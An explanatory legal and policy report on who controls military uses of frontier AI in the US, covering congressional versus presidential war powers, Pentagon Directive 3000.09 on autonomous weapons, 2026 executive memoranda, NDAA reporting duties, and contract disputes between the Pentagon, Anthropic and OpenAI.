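# Legislative versus executive authority over military uses of frontier AI

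## How the Constitution divides control of the military

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to create the armed forces, fund them and write the rules that govern them, and it gives the president command. Lawyers have argued about the boundary between these powers for more than two centuries. The argument now extends to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which private companies build and sell to many customers, including the military.

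An AI model that a company sells to the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the executive branch also calls the Department of War) to summarize supply reports can also propose targets for an air strike or search the location records of people living in Ohio. The company could restrict the last two uses in the sales contract, the secretary of defense could set a rule, the president could issue an order, or Congress could pass a law. These limits differ greatly in how firmly they bind and who can remove them.

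By March 2026 the military was running Anthropic's AI model Claude on classified networks through a system built by the software firm Palantir. *Military AI Policy by Contract*, by the procurement lawyer Tillipman (2026), cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets in the campaign against Iran.

Targeting is contested because it involves the decision to kill. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition depends on the operator's role rather than the machine's sophistication, and it includes weapons that an operator can override but need not direct. It excludes a model that only proposes targets for a person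 to approve. That distinction means less if the person approves targets faster than anyone could check them, which is roughly the concern critics raised at a Washington hearing in September 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. But the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, takes seriously the possibility that autonomous weapons might reduce both civilian and military deaths in some situations.

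Domestic surveillance means collecting or analyzing information about people inside the United States, and analysis matters most here. Congress wrote the existing surveillance statutes long before software could watch millions of people at once, so, as Rozenshtein argues, "lawful" now covers much more than it used to. He also grants that intelligence agencies might need AI analysis of public information to find real threats. Tillipman points out that parties who leave the term "domestic surveillance" undefined may later dispute whether it covers facts about a particular person that turn up incidentally during a broader task.

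### The powers of Congress and the president

The Constitution's text gives most military powers to Congress. Article I, section 8 empowers Congress to declare war, to raise and support armies, to provide and maintain a navy, and to "make Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval ...". Appropriations for the army may not run longer than two years. Section 8 also lets Congress pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out the federal government's powers, including those of its other departments and officers. Under section 9, no money may leave the Treasury without an appropriation made by law.

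The clause about rules for the armed forces probably matters more for AI than the better-known power to declare war. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Military Regulations*, this clause is the source of nearly all of Title 10, the part of federal law that organizes the Pentagon and the services. The criminal code for service members is also based partly on it. A statute on how soldiers may use an AI model would fit naturally among these laws.

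Article II is briefer. It vests "the executive Power" in the president and makes the president commander in chief. It also requires that the president "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed" (University of Chicago Press, *Article 2, Section 3*). This last clause puts the president in charge of carrying out the laws and obliges him to carry out even those he dislikes.

The Constitution does not define what a commander in chief may do. The *Defense Primer* (2025) on the president's authority, from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, collects the main interpretations. Alexander Hamilton, defending the draft Constitution, described the role as that of the "first general and admiral". In 1850 the Supreme Court described the power as "purely military", saying that the president directs the forces the law places at his command and uses them as he thinks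 most effective against the enemy.

An early Supreme Court case, *Little v. Barreme*, shows that a statute could limit the president's orders to the navy, even during hostilities. Congress had authorized the seizure of American ships sailing *to* French ports during limited hostilities with France. A naval commander acting on the president's orders seized a ship that he believed was coming *from* a French port. Chief Justice John Marshall held that the orders went beyond what Congress had allowed, and the Court refused to give them effect, although they might have been valid if Congress had passed no law.

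In an 1866 concurrence, Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote that Congress may pass any law essential to prosecuting a war unless it "interferes with the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on Congress's authority calls the line between regulating the forces and directing campaigns "elusive", and notes that courts have not tried to define the limits of each war power. An earlier report from the same office, summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *CRS Views Congressional Authority to Limit Military Operations*, found general agreement that Congress cannot direct campaigns but can regulate the conduct of hostilities "at least to some degree". A rule about AI targeting could count as either regulating the forces or directing a campaign, depending on how Congress writes it.

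### The steel seizure case

The Supreme Court's most important statement on the boundary came out of a labor dispute. In late 1951, while American troops were fighting in Korea, the steel companies and the United Steelworkers could not agree on new contracts. President Harry Truman referred the dispute to the federal Wage Stabilization Board in December. The board's report did not settle it, and on April 4, 1952, the union called a nationwide strike to begin at 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

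Truman believed that a stoppage would immediately endanger the war effort, because nearly all weapons contain steel. A few hours before the deadline, he issued Executive Order 10340, which directed the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

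Truman could instead have ordered the workers back for eighty days under the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains. But Congress had passed that act over his veto, and labor regarded it as hostile.

The steel companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled for them on April 30, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3 and decided it on June 2, less than eight weeks after the seizure. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to order the seizure had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Two statutes allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them and called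 the procedure in one "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had also voted down a proposal to give presidents an emergency power to seize plants in labor disputes.

The government also argued from military command, citing cases that upheld broad powers for commanders in a theater of war. Justice Black replied that taking private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". He also noted that the order read like a statute. Its preamble explained why the policy was desirable, and the order then announced the policy and authorized an official to write further rules. The government returned the mills to their owners, and the strike went ahead.

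Later courts have leaned less on Black's opinion than on a concurrence, a separate opinion by a justice who agreed with the result. Its author, Robert Jackson, had himself served as legal adviser to a president. FindLaw's *Implied Executive Powers* quotes two constitutional scholars who say the Court has cited it "in every significant Supreme Court decision" on the balance between the two branches. Jackson, in his *Youngstown* concurrence, argued that presidential powers are not fixed. They grow and shrink with what Congress has done, and he sorted the possibilities into three categories, which he called "somewhat over-simplified":

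1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His authority is then at its maximum, because he has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The president has only his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which both branches may have authority, or in which nobody is sure who does.
3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is then "at its lowest ebb": his own constitutional powers minus whatever powers Congress has over the matter.

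Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already enacted three procedures for such situations, and Truman had used none of them. A president can therefore act against the will of Congress without breaking an explicit ban.

### The three categories applied to military AI

Suppose first that Congress passes a law authorizing the Army to use commercial AI models to propose targets in a particular conflict. A president who then orders it is in the strongest position there is. To stop him, a challenger would usually have to show that the federal government as a whole lacks the power. For strikes abroad that is a very hard case to make. For data on Americans it is less hard, because the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and Congress cannot authorize what the Constitution forbids. (A separate rule, the nondelegation doctrine, also requires Congress to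 supply some guiding principle when it hands power over.)

Congress has mostly been silent on AI targeting. Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026 that Congress had imposed some reporting requirements and governance structures but had set no substantive rules on which AI applications the military may pursue. This silence suggests that AI targeting falls in Jackson's twilight zone. A government lawyer could argue that it belongs in his first category, which includes *implied* authorization, because Congress has for decades authorized the Pentagon to develop and buy weapons. Opponents could respond that general permission to buy weapons settles little about whether software may choose whom they hit. Both arguments are reasonable, and Congress has not resolved the question.

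Congressional silence also favors the branch that acts first. Jackson observed that congressional "inertia, indifference or quiescence" may in practice invite presidents to act alone, and the executive branch has been moving quickly. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress has started to respond. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

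Finally, if Congress forbids a use and the president orders it anyway, he would have to claim preclusive power, a presidential power that Congress cannot restrict by statute. Jackson wanted courts to examine any such claim "with caution". Its success would depend on which use Congress has banned. Jackson was willing to give the president the "widest latitude" in commanding force against the outside world, but not when the force "is turned inward". He was writing about steel mills, but the distinction applies fairly well to AI. A ban on using AI to analyze Americans' data should be harder for a president to defy than a ban on using AI to pick targets in a foreign war.

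How Congress words a targeting ban also affects whether the ban would survive a dispute with the president. Congress would have its strongest case if it forbade the Pentagon to buy any model for use in a weapon that fires without human approval, since Jackson wrote that Congress alone may determine how the government spends money on military procurement. Congress could also require a person to approve every strike that an AI model proposes. This would regulate how soldiers fight, but the power to make rules for the forces supports it, and Jackson thought Congress could use that power to "impinge upon even command functions", though only "to some unknown extent". If Congress instead forbade commanders to use AI in next week's assault on a named city, it would be close to directing a campaign, and the president would probably win the dispute. Most realistic proposals resemble the first two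 versions.

### Legal instruments and who can undo them

The categories determine which branch prevails when the two conflict. Most limits on military AI never lead to such a conflict, and for these the practical issue is what kind of document contains the limit. The table lists the kinds of document roughly from most to least durable, with the three special kinds of statute grouped under the general one.

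| Instrument | Who makes it | What it does | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or by two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Binds the whole executive branch, including the president | Congress, by a new statute; a court, if it finds the law unconstitutional |
| Authorization | Congress, by statute | Permits a program or activity and sets its terms, but supplies no money | Congress, by repealing it or letting it expire |
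| Appropriation | Congress, by statute | Supplies money for a stated purpose and period | Congress, by a new statute; otherwise it runs out |
| Funding limitation | Congress, as a clause in a statute | Forbids spending on a stated purpose, or until the executive meets a condition | Congress, by repealing the clause or not renewing it |
| Executive order | The president | Directs executive officials | The same president or any successor; Congress, within its powers; a court |
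| Department directive | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense | Sets policy inside the Pentagon | The same office; the president; Congress |
| Contract term | The Pentagon and a company | Binds those two parties | Both together, by amendment; often the government alone, by ending the contract |

A statutory limit on military AI is hard to enact and hard to repeal because both require Congress to pass a bill. If the president vetoes the limit, its supporters need two-thirds of each house to override the veto. Once the limit is law, a later president who opposes it cannot revoke it alone and needs a majority in both houses to pass a repeal.

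Defense spending normally requires two statutes. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy and authorizes programs each year, and a separate appropriations act provides the money. Congress can therefore authorize an AI program and leave it unfunded. ("Authorization" can also mean an authorization for use of military force, by which Congress approves a conflict.) Legislators like funding limitations because they can attach them to a bill that the Pentagon needs. But a limitation tied to one year's money usually lapses with that money, and its supporters have to get it passed again the next year.

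Congress's spending power depends on presidents accepting that only Congress can release money. The Heritage Foundation's *Appropriations Clause* calls Congress the "final arbiter" of public funds. During a government shutdown in October 2025, President Donald Trump invoked his role as commander in chief when he decided how to pay the troops. Bloomberg Government's *Limited Pushback Gives Trump Path to Full Defense Budget Control* (2025) warned that he could easily go on to claim control of the whole defense budget. It noted that even broad readings of the commander in chief clause had until then concerned decisions to take military action, not money. Jackson's account gives such a claim little support, since the president commands the army and navy but "only Congress can provide him an army or navy to command".

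Justia's *The President as Law Interpreter* explains that an executive order can have the force of law only if it rests on a statute or on the president's own constitutional powers, and stays within the limits that courts read into them. Truman's order failed that test. A department directive ranks below an executive order. The secretary's authority to issue one goes back to an act of Congress, the National Security Act of 1947, which placed the department under the secretary's "direction, authority, and control" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's 2025 *Defense Primer* on the department). The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is one such directive. A deputy secretary signed the current version in January 2023, and a deputy secretary could replace it at any time.

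Unlike a directive, a contract term gives the company a right to complain, but the right is weak. In an ordinary federal contract, Tillipman explains, the government may end the deal for its own convenience or order changes to it, and a company that objects must usually keep performing and seek money later. The term also does not carry over to the military's next supplier, which is Rozenshtein's main practical argument for legislation. If one company insists on limits, he argues, the government can get an unrestricted model from another, and only a statute survives a change of supplier or president. Some of the Pentagon's defenders agree with him about the company's role. Thayer (*In Claude We Trust?*, 2026) sides against Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over such terms, and says that setting the terms of war is a job for the federal government, "including Congress".

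Since January 2026, the Pentagon has preferred an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a purchased model for any purpose the law allows, whatever the seller's policy. Under such a term, if Congress has passed no statute on a use and no constitutional right prevents it, the only limits left are the executive branch's own orders and directives, which it can rewrite.

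## The Pentagon's own rules on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 governs how the Pentagon develops, buys, tests and uses weapons with autonomous functions. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the original in November 2012, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the 2023 revision. The directive sets standards for design and testing and requires senior officials to approve some weapons, but neither version bans a weapon outright. In 2023 Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for review under the directive, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

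Horowitz called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change". It lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise weapon developers and reviewers. Experts told Breaking Defense that the changes made the policy easier to follow without imposing major new limits.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also defines two narrower classes. An *operator-supervised* weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person can stop before it does unacceptable damage. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage.

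Much depends on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a type of target, such as one model of tank.

A commercial AI model that only proposes targets would probably escape the senior review that the directive requires for some autonomous weapons. If the model is part of a weapon system, that system is semi-autonomous. If the model is separate planning software, the directive may not apply, since it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, discusses treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

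The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and mines. Horowitz told DefenseScoop that other policies already covered cyber systems. The cyber exclusion matters for frontier AI because a model that attacks computer networks on its own needs no approval under Directive 3000.09, however much damage it could do.

### The senior review

An autonomous weapon that fits no exemption needs approval twice. The first approval comes before formal development, which for most programs begins after a preliminary design review. Three officials must agree: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's second-ranking officer. They check that:

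- the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment;
- the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask the operator for input;
- the design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- the developers have planned realistic tests, and lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

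The weapon needs approval again before it is fielded, which means made available for operational use, including as a prototype sent on real operations. At this stage, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the reviewers need results rather than plans. Tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's possible countermeasures. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. Lawyers must have finished a full review.

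An approved weapon must go through the approval process again if later changes to its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings take it substantially outside what officials approved. For a weapon that runs on an AI model, a software update could be enough to require a new approval.

Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at materiel (equipment rather than people). A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles is a typical case.
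3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again firing only at materiel.
4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic attack, against materiel.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023, and it will probably matter more as the military deploys more drones. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had versions of the other three exemptions. It also required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform be unable to pick new targets if it lost contact with its operator. The 2023 exemption omits that condition, although a weapon meant to pick new targets after losing contact would now count as autonomous and need review anyway.

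The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any one of four senior officials may request a waiver, and the directive sets no limit on how long it lasts. The 2012 directive did not allow the waiver to cover the legal review, but the 2023 waiver clause drops that exception. A separate paragraph still requires legal reviews for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the waiver does not extend to it. But after a waiver, the senior officials no longer have to verify that the legal review is complete.

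### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The human judgment standard applies to every weapon the directive covers, including those exempt from senior review. It is mainly a design requirement that the weapon *allow* commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force. Operators also need training, controls they can understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

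The directive never defines "appropriate", as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also notes. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service has explained that the standard means "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" the military uses a weapon, rather than manual control of it (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). On this reading, a person can assess the situation and launch a weapon that then operates autonomously.

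Suppose the Army buys an attack drone with a camera and software that recognizes vehicles. An operator watches the video, marks three tanks and releases the drone, which follows those tanks and strikes them without further instructions. The drone is semi-autonomous because the operator selected the tanks. It needs testing and a legal review, but not approval from the senior officials.

The manufacturer then offers a software update with a hunting mode. The operator draws a box on a map, sets a limit of one hour and orders the drone to attack any tank of a certain model inside the box. The operator has not seen these tanks and does not know how many there are. The update makes the drone an autonomous weapon, and no exemption applies, because it attacks rather than defends. The Army must send it through senior review before development and again before fielding, even if soldiers rarely use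 the hunting mode, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no autonomous mode.

The reviewers could approve the hunting mode on the grounds that a commander had exercised judgment by choosing the area, the time limit and the kind of target, and by checking for civilians nearby. They might refuse if the area contained a town or the patrol lasted a week. The directive lists factors for them to weigh but sets no maximum area or duration, and it does not require a person to approve each strike.

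A reasonable argument for leaving the standard open is that a crew defending a ship against missiles may have seconds to react, while a planner attacking a parked column may have hours, so a single numerical rule would suit one of them badly. But an open standard also makes it hard for outsiders to tell when the Pentagon has broken it.

The Pentagon has also publicly described Directive 3000.09 as stricter than its text. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department said the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop", and it sets out a procedure for approving weapons that engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

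The Pentagon does not discuss its past decisions, which might show what "appropriate" means in practice. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service found that "no weapon system is known to have gone through" the senior review, as Human Rights Watch (2023) reports. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews under the revised directive, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on any particular weapon.

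### The 2026 rewrite and the 2024 memorandum

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days to issue it and required a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had no fixed revision schedule before. The order gave little detail about the update's content. It required the update to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and to fit a wider policy of adopting AI faster.

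A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment. The 90 days ended on September 3. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

The same presidential memorandum removed an earlier set of limits. In October 2024, President Joe Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25). Its companion framework prohibited national security agencies from certain uses of AI, including tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights and removing human control from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Directive 3000.09 contains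 no comparable list of bans.

Trump's memorandum rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework and its list. The limits had lasted a little over nineteen months, and Trump did not need a vote in Congress to end them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justified the decision by saying that NSM-25 was outdated and had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

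The replacement memorandum forbids agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little because the law already prohibits it. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objects that the memorandum contains little information on how agencies should protect civil liberties. The memorandum did order a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, so more specific limits may exist, some of them secret. By its own terms, it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

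Directive 3000.09, by contrast, has survived three changes of party in the White House. One likely reason is that it does not ban any weapon and lets the Pentagon waive its main procedure, so new administrations have had little need to abolish it. Two documents are a small sample, but they suggest that an executive limit is more likely to outlast a president if it does not stop the executive from doing what it wants.

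### What Congress has added

Congress has required the Pentagon to report on the directive to the congressional defense committees. Basumallik and colleagues describe three such requirements, one in each of three successive NDAAs. Congress has not put the review process itself into law, although a Senate committee proposed doing so in June 2026.

| NDAA provision | What the Pentagon must report | When |
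|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, section 251 | Any change to Directive 3000.09, and the reasons for it | Within 30 days of the change |
| Fiscal 2025, section 1066 | Approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, including weapons that received a waiver | Every year through 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Each waiver, with the weapon or technology it covers, the rationale and the expected duration | Within 30 days of the waiver |

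None of these duties prevents the Pentagon from fielding a weapon. The deputy secretary can grant a waiver, and troops could use the weapon for up to a month before the committees learn of the waiver, which they cannot veto. If the Pentagon abolished the senior review, it would have to explain the change within 30 days, but it would then have no more waivers to report.

Basumallik and colleagues also find a gap in the waiver provision. The Pentagon must state how long it expects a waiver to last, but it need not tell Congress if it later extends the waiver. The annual reports might omit waivers from earlier years. Basumallik and colleagues recommend requiring updates on extensions and on waivers with no end date.

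The reports can still lead to limits. A committee that learns of a troubling waiver can question officials or restrict funding in the next defense bill. Without the report, it might not know what to forbid. The waiver notice must be unclassified, apart from an optional annex, and officials may hesitate to request a waiver they have to justify in writing. The effect of these requirements depends on whether members of Congress follow up, and it is hard to judge from public evidence.

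Other AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act follow a similar pattern. Section 1533 requires a framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models by June 2027 and assessments of its major AI systems by January 2028, but sets no minimum standard of performance. "Major" systems are those with at least 500 users a year, so the required assessments could miss a powerful model used by a small targeting team. Section 1535 required the Pentagon to establish a committee of senior officials by April 2026 to plan for more advanced AI. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it had done so. The committee's report is due on January 31, 2027.

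Congress used the same act to ban some AI products, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it did not write a prohibition on how the military uses American models in weapons.

### Internal rules compared with statutes

Speed is one advantage of internal rules. Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, while the House version of the 2027 defense bill would allow a year from enactment for a similar update. The Pentagon also has the engineers and test officers to decide, for example, when a software change requires new tests. Basumallik and colleagues, who favor more oversight by Congress, acknowledge that technical standards written into a statute can become outdated and be hard to adjust. An internal rule also avoids the constitutional dispute over whether Congress is directing a military campaign, because the executive is limiting itself.

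One argument against relying on internal rules is that the executive can easily revoke them, as NSM-25 showed. Another is that the Pentagon enforces them itself. A deputy secretary signs the directive and grants the waivers, and the reviewers work for the same department that wants the weapons. Human Rights Watch considers the directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

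The department is also under pressure to move fast. Its leaders want the Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027, according to the memo obtained by Vincent. Congress must authorize a new combatant command of this kind, but the memo notes that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass legislation. Hegseth, whose January 2026 AI strategy declared that "speed wins", is also responsible for the rules that could delay the new command's weapons.

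Defenders of internal rules can reply that the military has its own reasons to be careful. A drone that attacks friendly troops endangers its owners, and commanders will avoid weapons they cannot predict. This is a good argument for trusting the Pentagon to test its weapons, but a weaker one for trusting it with limits that mainly protect other people, such as civilians near a target or Americans whose data an AI model could search, because the military is harmed less when those limits fail.

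## Contract terms on how the military may use a commercial model

A company that sells an AI model to the military can set limits on its use in the contract, including limits that protect civilians and Americans whose data the military might search. Anthropic tried to keep two such limits in its work for the Pentagon, but talks over them collapsed in February 2026. OpenAI then reached its own agreement and published part of the text, so outsiders can check how much the published terms add to existing law.

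### The seller's standard license

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government-wide rulebook for purchases, directs agencies to buy commercial products when these meet their needs. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the current text of its chapter on commercial purchases, an agency takes software under the license that the seller customarily offers the public, unless that license conflicts with federal law or fails to meet the government's needs. The Department of War adopted this text on February 1, 2026, through its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*.

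The customary license for an AI model usually includes a usage policy listing what customers may not do with the model. The Pentagon's software rule, in the Department of War's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, gives the government only the rights in the license it obtained. An official who needs more rights must negotiate for them, and the new license must list each added right. Officials may not require a seller to give up rights in commercial software unless both sides agree.

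Suppose the Army wants to use a company's model to rank targets, but the company's public license forbids any use in weapons. Because the license does not meet the Army's needs, the Army can ask for a special one. The company can agree, perhaps for a higher price, or refuse. If it refuses, it keeps its rights and probably loses the sale.

### Other transaction agreements

The Pentagon often buys new technology through agreements that the law calls "other transactions". These are binding contracts but are exempt from many procurement laws, including those on competition and pricing. The Pentagon may use them for research, prototypes, and producing prototypes that succeed. The Congressional Research Service counted 496 Pentagon actions under such agreements in fiscal 2017 and 4,391 in fiscal 2022. Competitors have fewer ways to challenge these awards because the Government Accountability Office,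 which hears most protests over federal contracts, generally lacks jurisdiction.

Congress encouraged this growth with a 2017 law that required the secretary of defense to establish a preference for these agreements in science and prototyping programs. The law is reprinted in a note to the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. But Congress also requires reports on the agreements, and Pentagon leaders must justify in writing any prototype project above $500 million.

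Anthropic received a two-year prototype agreement of this kind in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. The standard-license rule therefore probably did not apply, and the company's protection depended on the terms it could negotiate.

### The 2025 awards and the "any lawful use" policy

Anthropic was one of four companies with such awards. OpenAI received one worth up to $200 million in June 2025. A month later the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Kelly (2025), a vice president at Google's public sector business, described its award as a "$200 million-ceiling contract". The four awards would total $800 million only if the office exercised every option.

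By the last quarter of 2025, the Pentagon and AI developers disagreed over permitted uses, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy memo, dated January 9, Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) shows similar wording in a signed deal, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a standard clause for all its contracts.

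Defense One (2026) read the order to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard that applies to force in general. The memo's other instructions fit that reading. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and judged the risks of moving too slowly greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment".

The order seems to conflict with the Pentagon's software rule. The February text of that rule states that "no contract clause" governs the government's rights in commercial software, because the license does. A mandatory clause on permitted uses appears to be such a clause. The Pentagon could respond that a restrictive license does not meet its needs and that any company that signs has agreed to the change. The conflict matters little for other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules.

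### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 26, 2026). Anthropic accepted nearly all military work, including operational planning and cyber operations. It refused two uses, which Amodei said its Pentagon contracts had never included.

The refusal on weapons was provisional. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current frontier models were too unreliable to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability research, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

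He objected to mass domestic surveillance on more basic grounds, calling it incompatible with democratic values and arguing that where it is legal, the law has failed to keep up with AI. As an example, he said the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model can combine them into a picture of someone's life, and do this for millions of people.

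The Pentagon denied wanting either use. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI "to conduct mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)" or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Common Dreams. Even so, a written ban would let a supplier dispute whether a particular operation was prohibited, and Hegseth's strategy was meant to end such disputes.

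The two sides may also have meant different things by the same words, as Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested. The drone with a hunting mode, for example, attacks any tank of a certain model inside a box that an operator has drawn on a map. Parnell could say that a human is involved, because the operator chose the box and the time limit. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that remove people from the loop "entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. The drone selects and engages its own targets, but it is debatable whether the operator is "entirely" out of the loop.

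The Pentagon sent what CBS News called its best and final offer on the night of February 25. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the new language came with "legalese" that would let the military disregard the safeguards at will. According to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026), officials had threatened to pull Anthropic's contract and take other steps by Friday, February 27. Amodei wrote that they had also threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon later designated it a supply chain risk, which led to lawsuits.

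### What OpenAI's contract forbids

On February 27, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. It announced red lines against using them for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It also asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. Google and xAI do not appear to have published comparable language, so outsiders cannot check which terms they accepted.

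The contract first allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The limits that follow come mostly from existing rules.

The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban therefore applies only where another rule already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, so if senior officials approved the hunting drone, the ban would probably not stop OpenAI's model from running it. Department policy can also change. In the January strategy, Hegseth ordered the creation of a "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive requirements not set by statute.

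OpenAI answers that its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examined that claim within days. The published text supports it only in part. The contract cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated January 25, 2023, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to law, regulation and policy without giving a date. A Pentagon lawyer could reasonably read it to mean whatever policy is in force when the military uses the model.

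The original surveillance terms have the same weakness. Intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment and a list of existing statutes, orders and directives. The contract bars using the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seems to allow monitoring under some constraint. It also bars its use for domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, the main statute against using troops as police, and other laws allow it.

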